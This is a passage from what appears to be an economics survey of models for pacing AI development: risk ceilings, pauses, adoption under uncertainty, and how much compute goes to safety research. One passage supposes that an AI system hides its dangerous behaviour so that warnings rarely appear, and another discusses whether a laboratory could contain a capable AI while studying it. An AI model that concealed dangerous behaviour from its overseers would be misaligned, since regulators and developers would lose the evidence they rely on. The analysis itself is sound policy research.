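This claim is narrower than some readers have taken it to be. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes the passage on step risk but still concludes that people should express caution by steering rather than braking. That doesn't follow, as the table shows, because a positive rate can be far below the present one. Whether the world is now above or below it depends on the size of today's state risk and on ζ, and no one has measured either. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, concludes more carefully that stopping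 technology has its own dangers, which may be larger or smaller than those of progress.

The planner has a stronger reason to pay for protection when more experiments are under way at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, with this policy response, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values and 3 if γ = 2. This higher limit depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at the same cost as one. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but safety equipment that every laboratory must buy does not. The higher limit also applies only once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, about 25 years from now in the simulation. Until then, the limit on ζ remains 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present this part of the model as an illustration and expect other plausible models to give different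 answers.

### Poor policy and rivalry

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the results could weaken or reverse if policy is far from optimal. Governments already seem to spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but undervaluing the future does not by itself reverse the argument about state risk. A rough calculation with the simulation's values shows that if the planner gives the future only a tenth of its proper weight, the hazard peaks about 80 years later, at about 0.9 percent a year, and the chance of surviving indefinitely falls from 65 to about 10 percent. But the hazard still eventually falls as people get richer, so faster growth still helps.

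The argument fails if wealth doesn't lead to more safety. Commenting on Aschenbrenner's 2019 announcement, Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. More income won't make them safer unless they solve that problem, and if they did solve it, they could have both high consumption and very low risk at today's incomes. This objection is stronger than the complaint that governments are short-sighted, because the falling hazard depends on wealth making countries more cautious.

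In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They reject the inference that governments should leave AI alone.

### Safety on a fixed timetable

The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In practice, governments and companies can often advance some technologies and hold back others. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk more than any change in the overall pace. Leigh similarly separates dangerous capability from defensive capacity, so that the effect of growth depends on which grows faster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* responds to John von Neumann's doubts about prohibiting technology by arguing that giving protective technologies even a few years to get ahead could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

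Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of an uneven acceleration that ends in disaster. Let the hazard be

λ = A · x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here x stands for protective tools and policies that improve over time regardless of what happens to technology. Suppose A grows as the square root of 1 + t. The hazard then falls quickly enough for the cumulative risk to level off at 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If A grows faster, as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero.

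This example resembles a common worry about AI. A reader commenting on Aschenbrenner's 2019 post raised the argument that slower growth would give researchers more time to make AI safe, and asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk concern the next 20 to 100. Faster economic growth would shorten the model's timescale, since technology advances as far in 20 years at 10 percent growth as in 100 years at 2 percent. But legislatures, treaties and long-term tests of how an AI behaves may not speed up fivefold. The more safety depends on them, the closer the world is to the counterexample, and the stronger the case for slowing only the dangerous technology, as proposed pauses in AI development would do.

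## Adopting slowly while the dangers are still being learned

A society may also adopt a technology slowly because it does not yet know whether the technology is dangerous. Here, society is not waiting for researchers to make the technology safer. The technology stays the same, and society only learns whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this kind of waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, with harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks in mind.

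### The value of waiting in two periods

Suppose, for example, that a new technology would earn a sector of the economy an extra $10 billion in each of two periods, but has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Any danger would become known at the end of the first period. In the second period, a dangerous technology would cost any sector using it a net $D billion. A sector that had already adopted it would have a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back.

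If the sector adopts at once, its expected gain is

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × D = 18 − 0.1 × D.

If it waits and adopts only if the technology proves safe, it expects 0.8 × 10, or 8. Adopting at once is better only if D is below 100.

When D is 150, waiting is worth 8, adopting at once is worth 3, and never adopting is worth nothing. Waiting is best, but a cost-benefit test that compared only the other two choices would approve the technology. When D is 50, adopting at once is worth 13, so it is better than waiting. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, starting in the sectors with the least to lose. Waiting can be better only because a sector might be unable to switch back. If every sector could, adopting at once would be worth 18 however large D was.

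### Why adoption starts slowly and speeds up

Acemoglu and Lensman's full model has many sectors and no fixed date at which the truth comes out. The technology is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous, a disaster arrives at a hazard rate of λ, and from then on the technology does damage wherever people use it. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability after t years is

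p(t) = p₀ · e^(−λt) / (p₀ · e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀).

In the calibration, p₀ is 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. The probability of danger falls to 8.4 percent after 20 quiet years and to 3.3 percent after 40.

Let O and N be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N. After a disaster, the damage is d times N, and a sector that has adopted is stuck with probability η. In slightly changed notation, the planner adopts the technology in a sector once

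N − O > p · λ · η · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) · N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, p · λ · η is the rate at which a disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the bracket is the lifetime loss if that happens.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent, the old technology's growth at 2 percent and η at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors. The table gives the adoption dates implied by their formulas. The last two rows are for firms that bear only part of the damage.

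| Who decides, and growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| Planner, 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |
| Firms, 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 27 | Year 31 |
| Firms, 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 33 | Year 40 |

In the first row, the first half of the sectors take 17 years to adopt and the second half take eight. The greatest damage worth risking is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of danger, so it doubles when that probability falls from 8 to 4 percent and doubles again when it falls to 2 percent. This acceleration in adoption depends on sectors differing in how much damage they could suffer. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman find that if sectors differ instead in how much they would gain, the best path with learning starts quickly and then slows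 down.

The initial wait is long partly also because the two technologies are equally productive in year 0, so waiting sacrifices almost no output at first. If the new technology started out 50 percent more productive and grew by 2.6 percent a year, about 12 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately and all of them by year 29.

### Why a better technology can call for more delay

In the table, the planner brings the faster-growing technology into its first sector nine years sooner but into its last sector 16 years later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with productivity, as it would if a better language model also wrote better disinformation, so the losses in a sector that gets stuck with the technology keep growing. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss is worth 71 times its first-year amount if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8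 percent.

The two-period example works the same way. Suppose the technology improves so that both the gain and the damage double in the second period. Waiting still costs 10 but now avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × D instead of 0.1 × D. A sector with a D of 75 should adopt the slowly improving technology at once but wait before adopting the faster-improving one.

If damage does not grow with the technology, or is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner. The model also requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, since otherwise the value of the future is infinite. To represent the 10 percent growth in Jones's model, it would need a discount rate above 10 percent, which would make welfare 30 years from now count for less than a twentieth as much as welfare today.

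### Why firms move too fast, and why one tax is not enough

A firm weighs the same gain against only the damage it would bear itself. In the table, firms bear the square root of the social damage, so if a sector would cause damage equal to four times its output, its firms bear only twice its output. Firms then complete adoption 12 years too early in the slower case and 19 years too early in the faster one.

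Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm a firm does to others. This works here if the government can set a different rate for each sector, but generally not if it must set one rate for all. Suppose that, in the two-period example, a dangerous technology would do 50 in damage to society if banks used it and 150 if social media platforms did. The banks would bear 40 of their damage and the platforms only 20. With a one-in-ten chance of disaster and getting stuck, the banks expect to lose 4 and the platforms 2, so both adopt at once to gain 10 each. Only the banks should adopt at once, because the expected loss to society is 5 from the banks and 15 from the platforms. A uniform tax must exceed 8 to deter the platforms, but the banks stop adopting once it exceeds 6.

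Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can restore the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also bear the most damage themselves. If the ranking is exactly reversed, so that the most damaging sectors bear the least, the best uniform tax keeps every sector from adopting the technology until a certain date and then lets them all adopt it at once, as a general moratorium would.

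Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. Some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation. Regulators would need to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the European Union's AI Act already sorts AI systems by intended use.

### Learning by using

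In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn the truth about the technology at the same speed however many of them use it. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real use.

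The change can reverse the advice. Suppose the danger is discovered only if somebody uses the technology in the first period. If nobody does, the sector with a D of 150 enters the second period still facing a 20 percent chance of losing 150 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 10. It would never adopt, so waiting is worth 0, while adopting at once is still worth 3.

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses that society adopts. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 per period and, if harmful, does damage of 40, with no discounting. Without learning, AI is worth using only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25 percent. If people can learn from use and reverse it, the limit rises to 40 percent, because a bad first period leads them to stop and a good one lets them continue with confidence. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript would put the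 limit at 67 percent, but this does not follow from the payoffs in the model.)

If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use leads an optimistic planner to adopt more slowly and a pessimistic one to adopt faster. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the planner should start with two-thirds of possible uses instead of all of them, and at 28 percent, with about 43 percent instead of none. Above about 29 percent, the planner should not adopt at all, because the information gained is not worth the risk.

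Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms he is mostly concerned with, which are like those Acemoglu and Lensman list. Researchers can test in a laboratory how an AI tutor answers questions, but not how students and schools will change once everyone has one. Still, learning from use does not require everyone to take part. In the two-period example, a sector with a D of 50 would adopt at once, and the sector with a D of 150 could learn about the dangers from its experience. The case for rapid adoption everywhere is strong only if small trials reveal little.

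### Rules for regulators who know less than developers

A regulator may not know how an AI developer learns or what it has learned so far. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a developer that learns privately as its research advances and decides when to stop. They look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case. That rule charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further tax on research up to a set level, and prohibits research beyond it.

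The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so if bad news makes the developer want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. There is no tax below the limit because a tax that rose with each step of research could distort the developer's decision to stop. The limit deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a developer gains 1 from each unit of research if the technology is safe and loses 3 if it is dangerous. At an 80 percent chance of safety, it would continue indefinitely. A regulator with the same belief would stop at some point because it also counts a social loss that rises with the square of the amount of research.

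Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad for society. This case arises when the absence of disaster keeps the developer just confident enough to continue. The regulator can raise the limit over time, but only in response to what it has learned.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a developer who disagrees with society about the danger. Suppose society sees a 10 percent chance that a product will do $1 billion of harm, the developer sees a 1 percent chance, and the product would earn $50 million. Even if the developer must pay for all the harm, it expects to pay $10 million and releases the product, while society expects $100 million of harm.

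An upfront tax based on the regulator's own estimate would prevent this release, but it would not lead to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects a trial to go well, so it values the trial too highly and includes too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

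Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the product to a trial of a certain size, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome whatever the developer believes. An earlier version, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), held that regulatory approval alone was not enough and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability for harm.

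In this model, the first users in a trial provide the most information. Under one plausible setting, a trial a quarter of the size needed to guarantee useful information has a 50 percent chance of producing it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model as a real example.

### When the first disaster is the last

All these models assume that people survive a disaster and can respond to it. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Lensman leave existential risk to Jones. Yet they get their 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. Their calibration therefore applies a probability based largely on fears of extinction to damage of a few times a sector's output.

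If extinction is put into their model with nothing else changed, the disaster arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Caution could not prevent it, so the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. Caution makes sense only if the danger depends on what people do with AI. But if danger appears only through use, as in Gans's model, people learn nothing by waiting.

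Using the technology no longer teaches anything useful either. In the earlier examples, learning is valuable because bad news changes what people do next, but after extinction nobody can act on the news. People can only ever learn that humanity is still alive. Survival will make the planner more confident, but the planner can allow for that in advance by deciding on the first day what to do at each later date if people are still alive.

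Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being lethal, and a lethal technology has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone in each period of use. People who survive the first period can lower their estimate that the technology is lethal from 20 to 11 percent, but they had to take a 10 percent risk of extinction to learn this. If they had waited a period and then used the technology for one period, they would have faced the same 10 percent risk.

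Gradual adoption also protects people less when the danger is extinction. It limits the damage in these models because a mistake in one sector harms mainly that sector, but an AI might be able to cause extinction from a single laboratory. A small trial is then safer only if it is less likely to cause extinction. If a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid it. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand, but liability could not be enforced after extinction.

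Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because every surviving society has a record of zero extinctions, whatever risk it ran. If a technology carried a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the level at which Jones's planners disagree so sharply, humanity would still have an 82 percent chance of surviving 20 years. Someone who initially saw a 20 percent chance that a technology carried this risk rather than none should still put that chance at 17 percent after humanity had survived 20 years.

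Survival is some evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. If 200 of 1,000 worlds have a technology with a 5 percent yearly hazard and the other 800 have a safe one, about 74 of the dangerous worlds and all 800 safe ones survive 20 years, so a survivor should be more confident that its technology is safe. But this reasoning applies only if the danger was present throughout. If AI becomes lethal only at a level of capability that nobody has yet reached, surviving until then is no evidence about that danger, and the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous should remain at 20 percent.

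Waiting becomes valuable again if a dangerous technology is likely to give a survivable warning, such as a failed test or a smaller accident. If a dangerous technology would give such a warning half the time, seeing none lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20 percent to 11 percent. If it would give one only a tenth of the time, perhaps because an AI system hides its dangerous behaviour, the estimate falls only to 18 percent. A hard limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's does not depend on such warnings, but it would protect much less if the regulator raised it after every year without a disaster.

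## When a pause buys enough safety research

Waiting is worth more if researchers can use the time to make the technology safer. A month of delay helps if the research done in that month reduces expected harm by more than the benefits lost by waiting. Models of such a pause differ mainly in which losses they include and in how much they assume the research reduces the risk.

Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021. Humanity can launch a superintelligent AI at any time. A safe AI would protect people from every other danger, and an unsafe one would kill everyone. Safety research lowers the risk of launching, δ, at a rate s. Meanwhile, other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could wipe out humanity at a rate m. If humanity launches after t years, its chance of survival is

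e^(−mt) · (1 − δ(t)).

Waiting a little longer raises this chance as long as

s · δ > m · (1 − δ).

The left side is the fall in the launch risk. The right side is the chance that another danger kills humanity during the wait, when the AI would have been safe. The two are equal at δ = m/(m + s), so humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to that level. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, that level is just under 1 percent, which takes 29 years to reach from a 20 percent risk. If the other dangers were ten times as likely to cause extinction, humanity should launch at about 9 percent, after eight years.

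### The cost of delaying growth

In Jones's model, waiting also postpones faster growth. Houlden added a six-month pause to the version in which a planner decides how long to run an AI. Consumption grows by 30 percent a year while the AI runs and by 2 percent otherwise. The pause lowers the yearly extinction hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Houlden found that the pause raised welfare only if utility had low curvature, and then only if the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The gains reached 3.3 percent of welfare, and the losses were around 0.4 percent.

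Low curvature strengthens the case for a pause because the planner runs the AI for decades and benefits from the lower hazard throughout. But higher curvature weakens the case less than these results suggest, because a planner who gains little from AI also loses little by waiting for it. Under Houlden's assumptions, with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, a pause that lowers the hazard to 0.9 percent raises welfare by about 0.2 percent.

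Houlden also calculated the best pause length if each year of pausing lowers the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. The original post concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the first version missed.

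When the risk in Jones's model is one-time, waiting can lower welfare only slightly. At γ = 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth if the only alternative were never to adopt AI. But postponing that growth by a year lowers welfare by at most 0.7 out of 342, which is as bad as a 0.2 percent chance of extinction. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the planner should keep waiting while the risk is above about 1.6 percent, a threshold that falls as ordinary growth makes people richer. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best delay is about 14 years.

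The planner loses more by waiting if AI would also lengthen lives. If AI halved the death rate, the planner should adopt it at a risk of about 5 percent, still far below the 29 percent the same planner would accept if the only alternative were never adopting it.

### Waiting while people die

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives more weight to the people who die during a delay. The paper takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

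If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − δ) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. This figure doesn't mean that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because the comparison leaves out the option of waiting and treats the thousandth year of a life as being worth as much as the next one. It also depends on very long lives. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

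Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk over time. The rule for when to launch becomes

δ = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the ordinary death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. This is close to Binder's rule, but ordinary deaths now count as a cost of waiting. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch at a risk of 19 percent, instead of just under 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, they should wait eight months instead of 29 years.

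The table gives the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The future is discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
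| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The best delay is longest when research is neither very fast nor very slow. With an initial risk of 50 percent and the assumptions of the first row, people should launch at once if research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, because too many of them would die before the AI became much safer. They should wait 9.4 years if research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, but only 1.7 years at 90 percent, because the risk soon becomes very small.

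The shortest of these delays depend on an unrealistic death rate. The model assumes a constant 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life but would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the actual death rate and a rough allowance for ageing during the wait, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent is about ten years instead of eight months. For a starting risk of 5 percent, launching immediately is still best.

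Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, AI capable enough to launch is ten years away, and research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once the AI arrives, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, falls to 25 percent for a year, and is much lower after that. The best pause before launching is about four months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 or 80 percent.

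If people could also speed up the ten years of development, and the initial risk were 20 or 50 percent, they should skip those years entirely and pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Testing a system removes the need to fix its launch date in advance. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk is unknown and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios, but only if the people in charge are willing to act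 on bad results.

The best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people may not survive a long delay, while healthy young people can wait longer and have more to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom argues that prioritising the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch. People who also care about future generations should be more patient, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. For them, Binder's rule is the better guide.

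### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

By 2026, proposals to slow AI development had become specific enough for economists to model. Gan describes two of them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Dario Amodei argued that slower gains in capability could give researchers another year or two for alignment research, for studying what happens inside AI models, and for testing. He also believes that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones.

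The AI Futures Project listed four options for regulating American companies:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced AI, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research;
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, for example those from nine months earlier;
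- a cap on the existential risk each company may cause, for example 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

A cap of 1 percent a month allows a lot of risk to build up. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the monthly risks would add up to 0.54, which means a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

The length of a pause is also limited, because a rival country might take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped. Gan treats that year as a fixed deadline and asks whether a regulator can promise to keep both the risk and the delay within limits.

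### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers, and 5 percent to safety research, and capability, F, takes 18 months to rise from 0 (an AI that can fully automate software engineering) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Better AI speeds up the research, so the second half of the rise takes only three months.

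Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, K, that makes every later model less dangerous. In slightly changed notation, the hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + q(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−K).

Here h(F) is the state risk from having a model of capability F, and q(F) · Ḟ is the step risk from making it more capable. Knowledge lowers both by the same proportion.

*Safety productivity* is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Nobody has measured it, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share and computing power not growing. For the pause to lower the chance that much, each month of safety research must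 remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity.

Both the 75 percent and the fitted productivity are therefore judgments. They are connected, because a smaller estimate of what a risk cap could achieve would have lowered the fitted productivity.

Moving all computing power into safety research would give it 20 times its usual amount, but knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the amount used. The main calculation then has four steps:

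- Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard must therefore fall about 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings.
- At the fitted productivity, with all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take 17.2 months.
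- Development takes 18 months at full speed and may finish at most 12 months late, so 30 months are available.
- Since 17.2 is 0.57 of 30, safety productivity must be at least 0.57 of the fitted value. Below that, no policy can keep both promises.

A stricter ceiling would require higher productivity. With the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent for each of three companies, the minimum rises to about 0.64. If the estimated chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75 and Gan's ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would fall to about 0.35.

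### Learning first and developing later

The minimum of 0.57 is too optimistic because it assumes that the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for 30 months while still developing AI. Gan therefore considers a policy that would work in practice, in which the laboratory spends the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its usual development path a year late.

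The second stage is possible because computing power quadruples during the first. Capability research that would have needed half the laboratory's computing power now needs an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a working policy nor rule one out.

If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If safety research is 0.69 times as productive, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance. Comparing that 8 percent with the 75 percent understates the policy's benefit, because full speed would also be more dangerous if safety research were less productive.

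Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The share is fairly small because services become much more valuable once development is complete, but customers lose everything over the first two years, since they receive no services until month 30. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, it could choose a version with 7.5 months of initial learning. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and an 8 percent risk would remain. Better evidence about productivity would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses.

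The chance of catastrophe depends more on how a laboratory keeps below the ceiling than on the ceiling itself. Gan also considers a laboratory that develops AI at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there. It finishes within the same year of delay, but at the fitted productivity its chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for a laboratory that learns first. Both obey the ceiling, but the one that starts at full speed spends more than a year close to it. A regulator who cares about the total risk should therefore limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

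### Whether to pause early or late

Gan recommends pausing at the start, while Bostrom often recommends hurrying and pausing at the end. Gan's measure of the value of a month's pause is

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard from the current model.

A month's pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, reduces the later cumulative risk of 1.386 by about 0.119 and adds only about 0.002 to the risk while the laboratory waits. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model has become dangerous and little later risk is left to reduce.

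Delaying a pause becomes more attractive if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge about early models is of little use for later ones. Gan tests both by tripling productivity over the course of development and letting half of the early knowledge become useless. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9, but the timing makes little difference. Pausing at month 9 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent, while pausing at the start lowers it to 30 percent. If development took 36 months instead of 18, choosing the best date rather than pausing at the start would lower the chance by about six percentage points.

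In Bostrom's scenario with AI ten years away, safety research becomes more than 20 times as fast when the finished system arrives, compared with a tripling in Gan's test. Bostrom also places the main danger at the launch, so people can study a finished AI fairly safely for months. In Gan's model, the AI is dangerous before anyone decides that it is finished. If a laboratory developed AI at full speed and then paused for 3.6 months just before completion, the chance of catastrophe during the pause alone would be about 77 percent, even if all computing power went to safety research.

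A late pause therefore makes sense only if the laboratory can contain a very capable AI while studying it. Anyone who doubts that it can should prefer an early pause, even if early safety research is much less productive.

### If safety research achieves little

A ceiling on risk and a rule for dividing computing power fail in different ways when safety research is weak. The table compares the two. Under Gan's ceiling, the laboratory slows down only when it reaches the ceiling. The rule gives 7.7 percent of computing power to capability research, 25 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is always 75 percent.

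| Safety productivity | Delay under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Chance of catastrophe under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

When research is weak, the laboratory needs much longer to make each new model safe enough to meet the ceiling. It spends so many months near the ceiling that the total risk is higher than at full speed. If Gan instead leaves the underlying danger unchanged and halves productivity, the chance of catastrophe at full speed rises to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. But development finishes almost 33 months late, so the regulator still breaks its promise about delay.

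Fixed shares keep the delay at a year regardless of productivity but do not guarantee any level of safety. If safety research achieved nothing, they would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model. Requiring the laboratory to use older models for its research would raise the chance by 17 points.

A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. This benefit disappears if the pause starts after about month 13. Moving faster could also raise the chance of catastrophe if rapid progress is itself especially dangerous. Critics of pauses raise this concern when they warn of a burst of development afterwards.

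### Who should give up computing power

Moving computing power to safety research is an alternative to a pause. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses the same economic model to compare taking that computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays AI progress, which gives safety research more time but also keeps each AI model in use for longer before the next one arrives.

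The policy mentioned earlier, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, takes resources only from customers and involves no delay. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. Letting the laboratory cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point in the rules Gan tested, so at this budget most of the benefit comes without slowing AI.

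The laboratory should do more of this safety research early. What it learns early protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less because the models they use are still relatively weak.

Whether safety research should take computing power only from customer services or also from capability research depends on what happens when development is complete. The laboratory then no longer needs capability research. If it can give the freed computing power to customers, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so they are better off giving up some services now than waiting longer for the finished AI. If it cannot, delay harms customers less, and capability research should give up some computing power too. In Gan's main case, the answer changes when customers' share of computing power after completion is 63.5 percent.

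A given cut to capability research also causes less delay if that research already has a larger share of computing power. According to its 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of one leading laboratory's spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers. Gan calculates that if capability research has more than 64 percent, taking computing power from it does less harm than taking it from customer services, even if customers could use everything that capability research frees. Capability research should also contribute more if society wants a much larger safety programme, because each further cut to customer services does more harm than the last.

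A regulator could set these shares before learning how productive safety research is. Gan finds that a fixed share does nearly as well as one chosen with full knowledge, provided that safety research doesn't also make AI more capable. If it does, the regulator can't tell in advance how much service customers will lose or how long development will take. The AI Futures Project warns that safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, so a company could meet a required safety share with work that mainly improves its products.

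## Competition between developers

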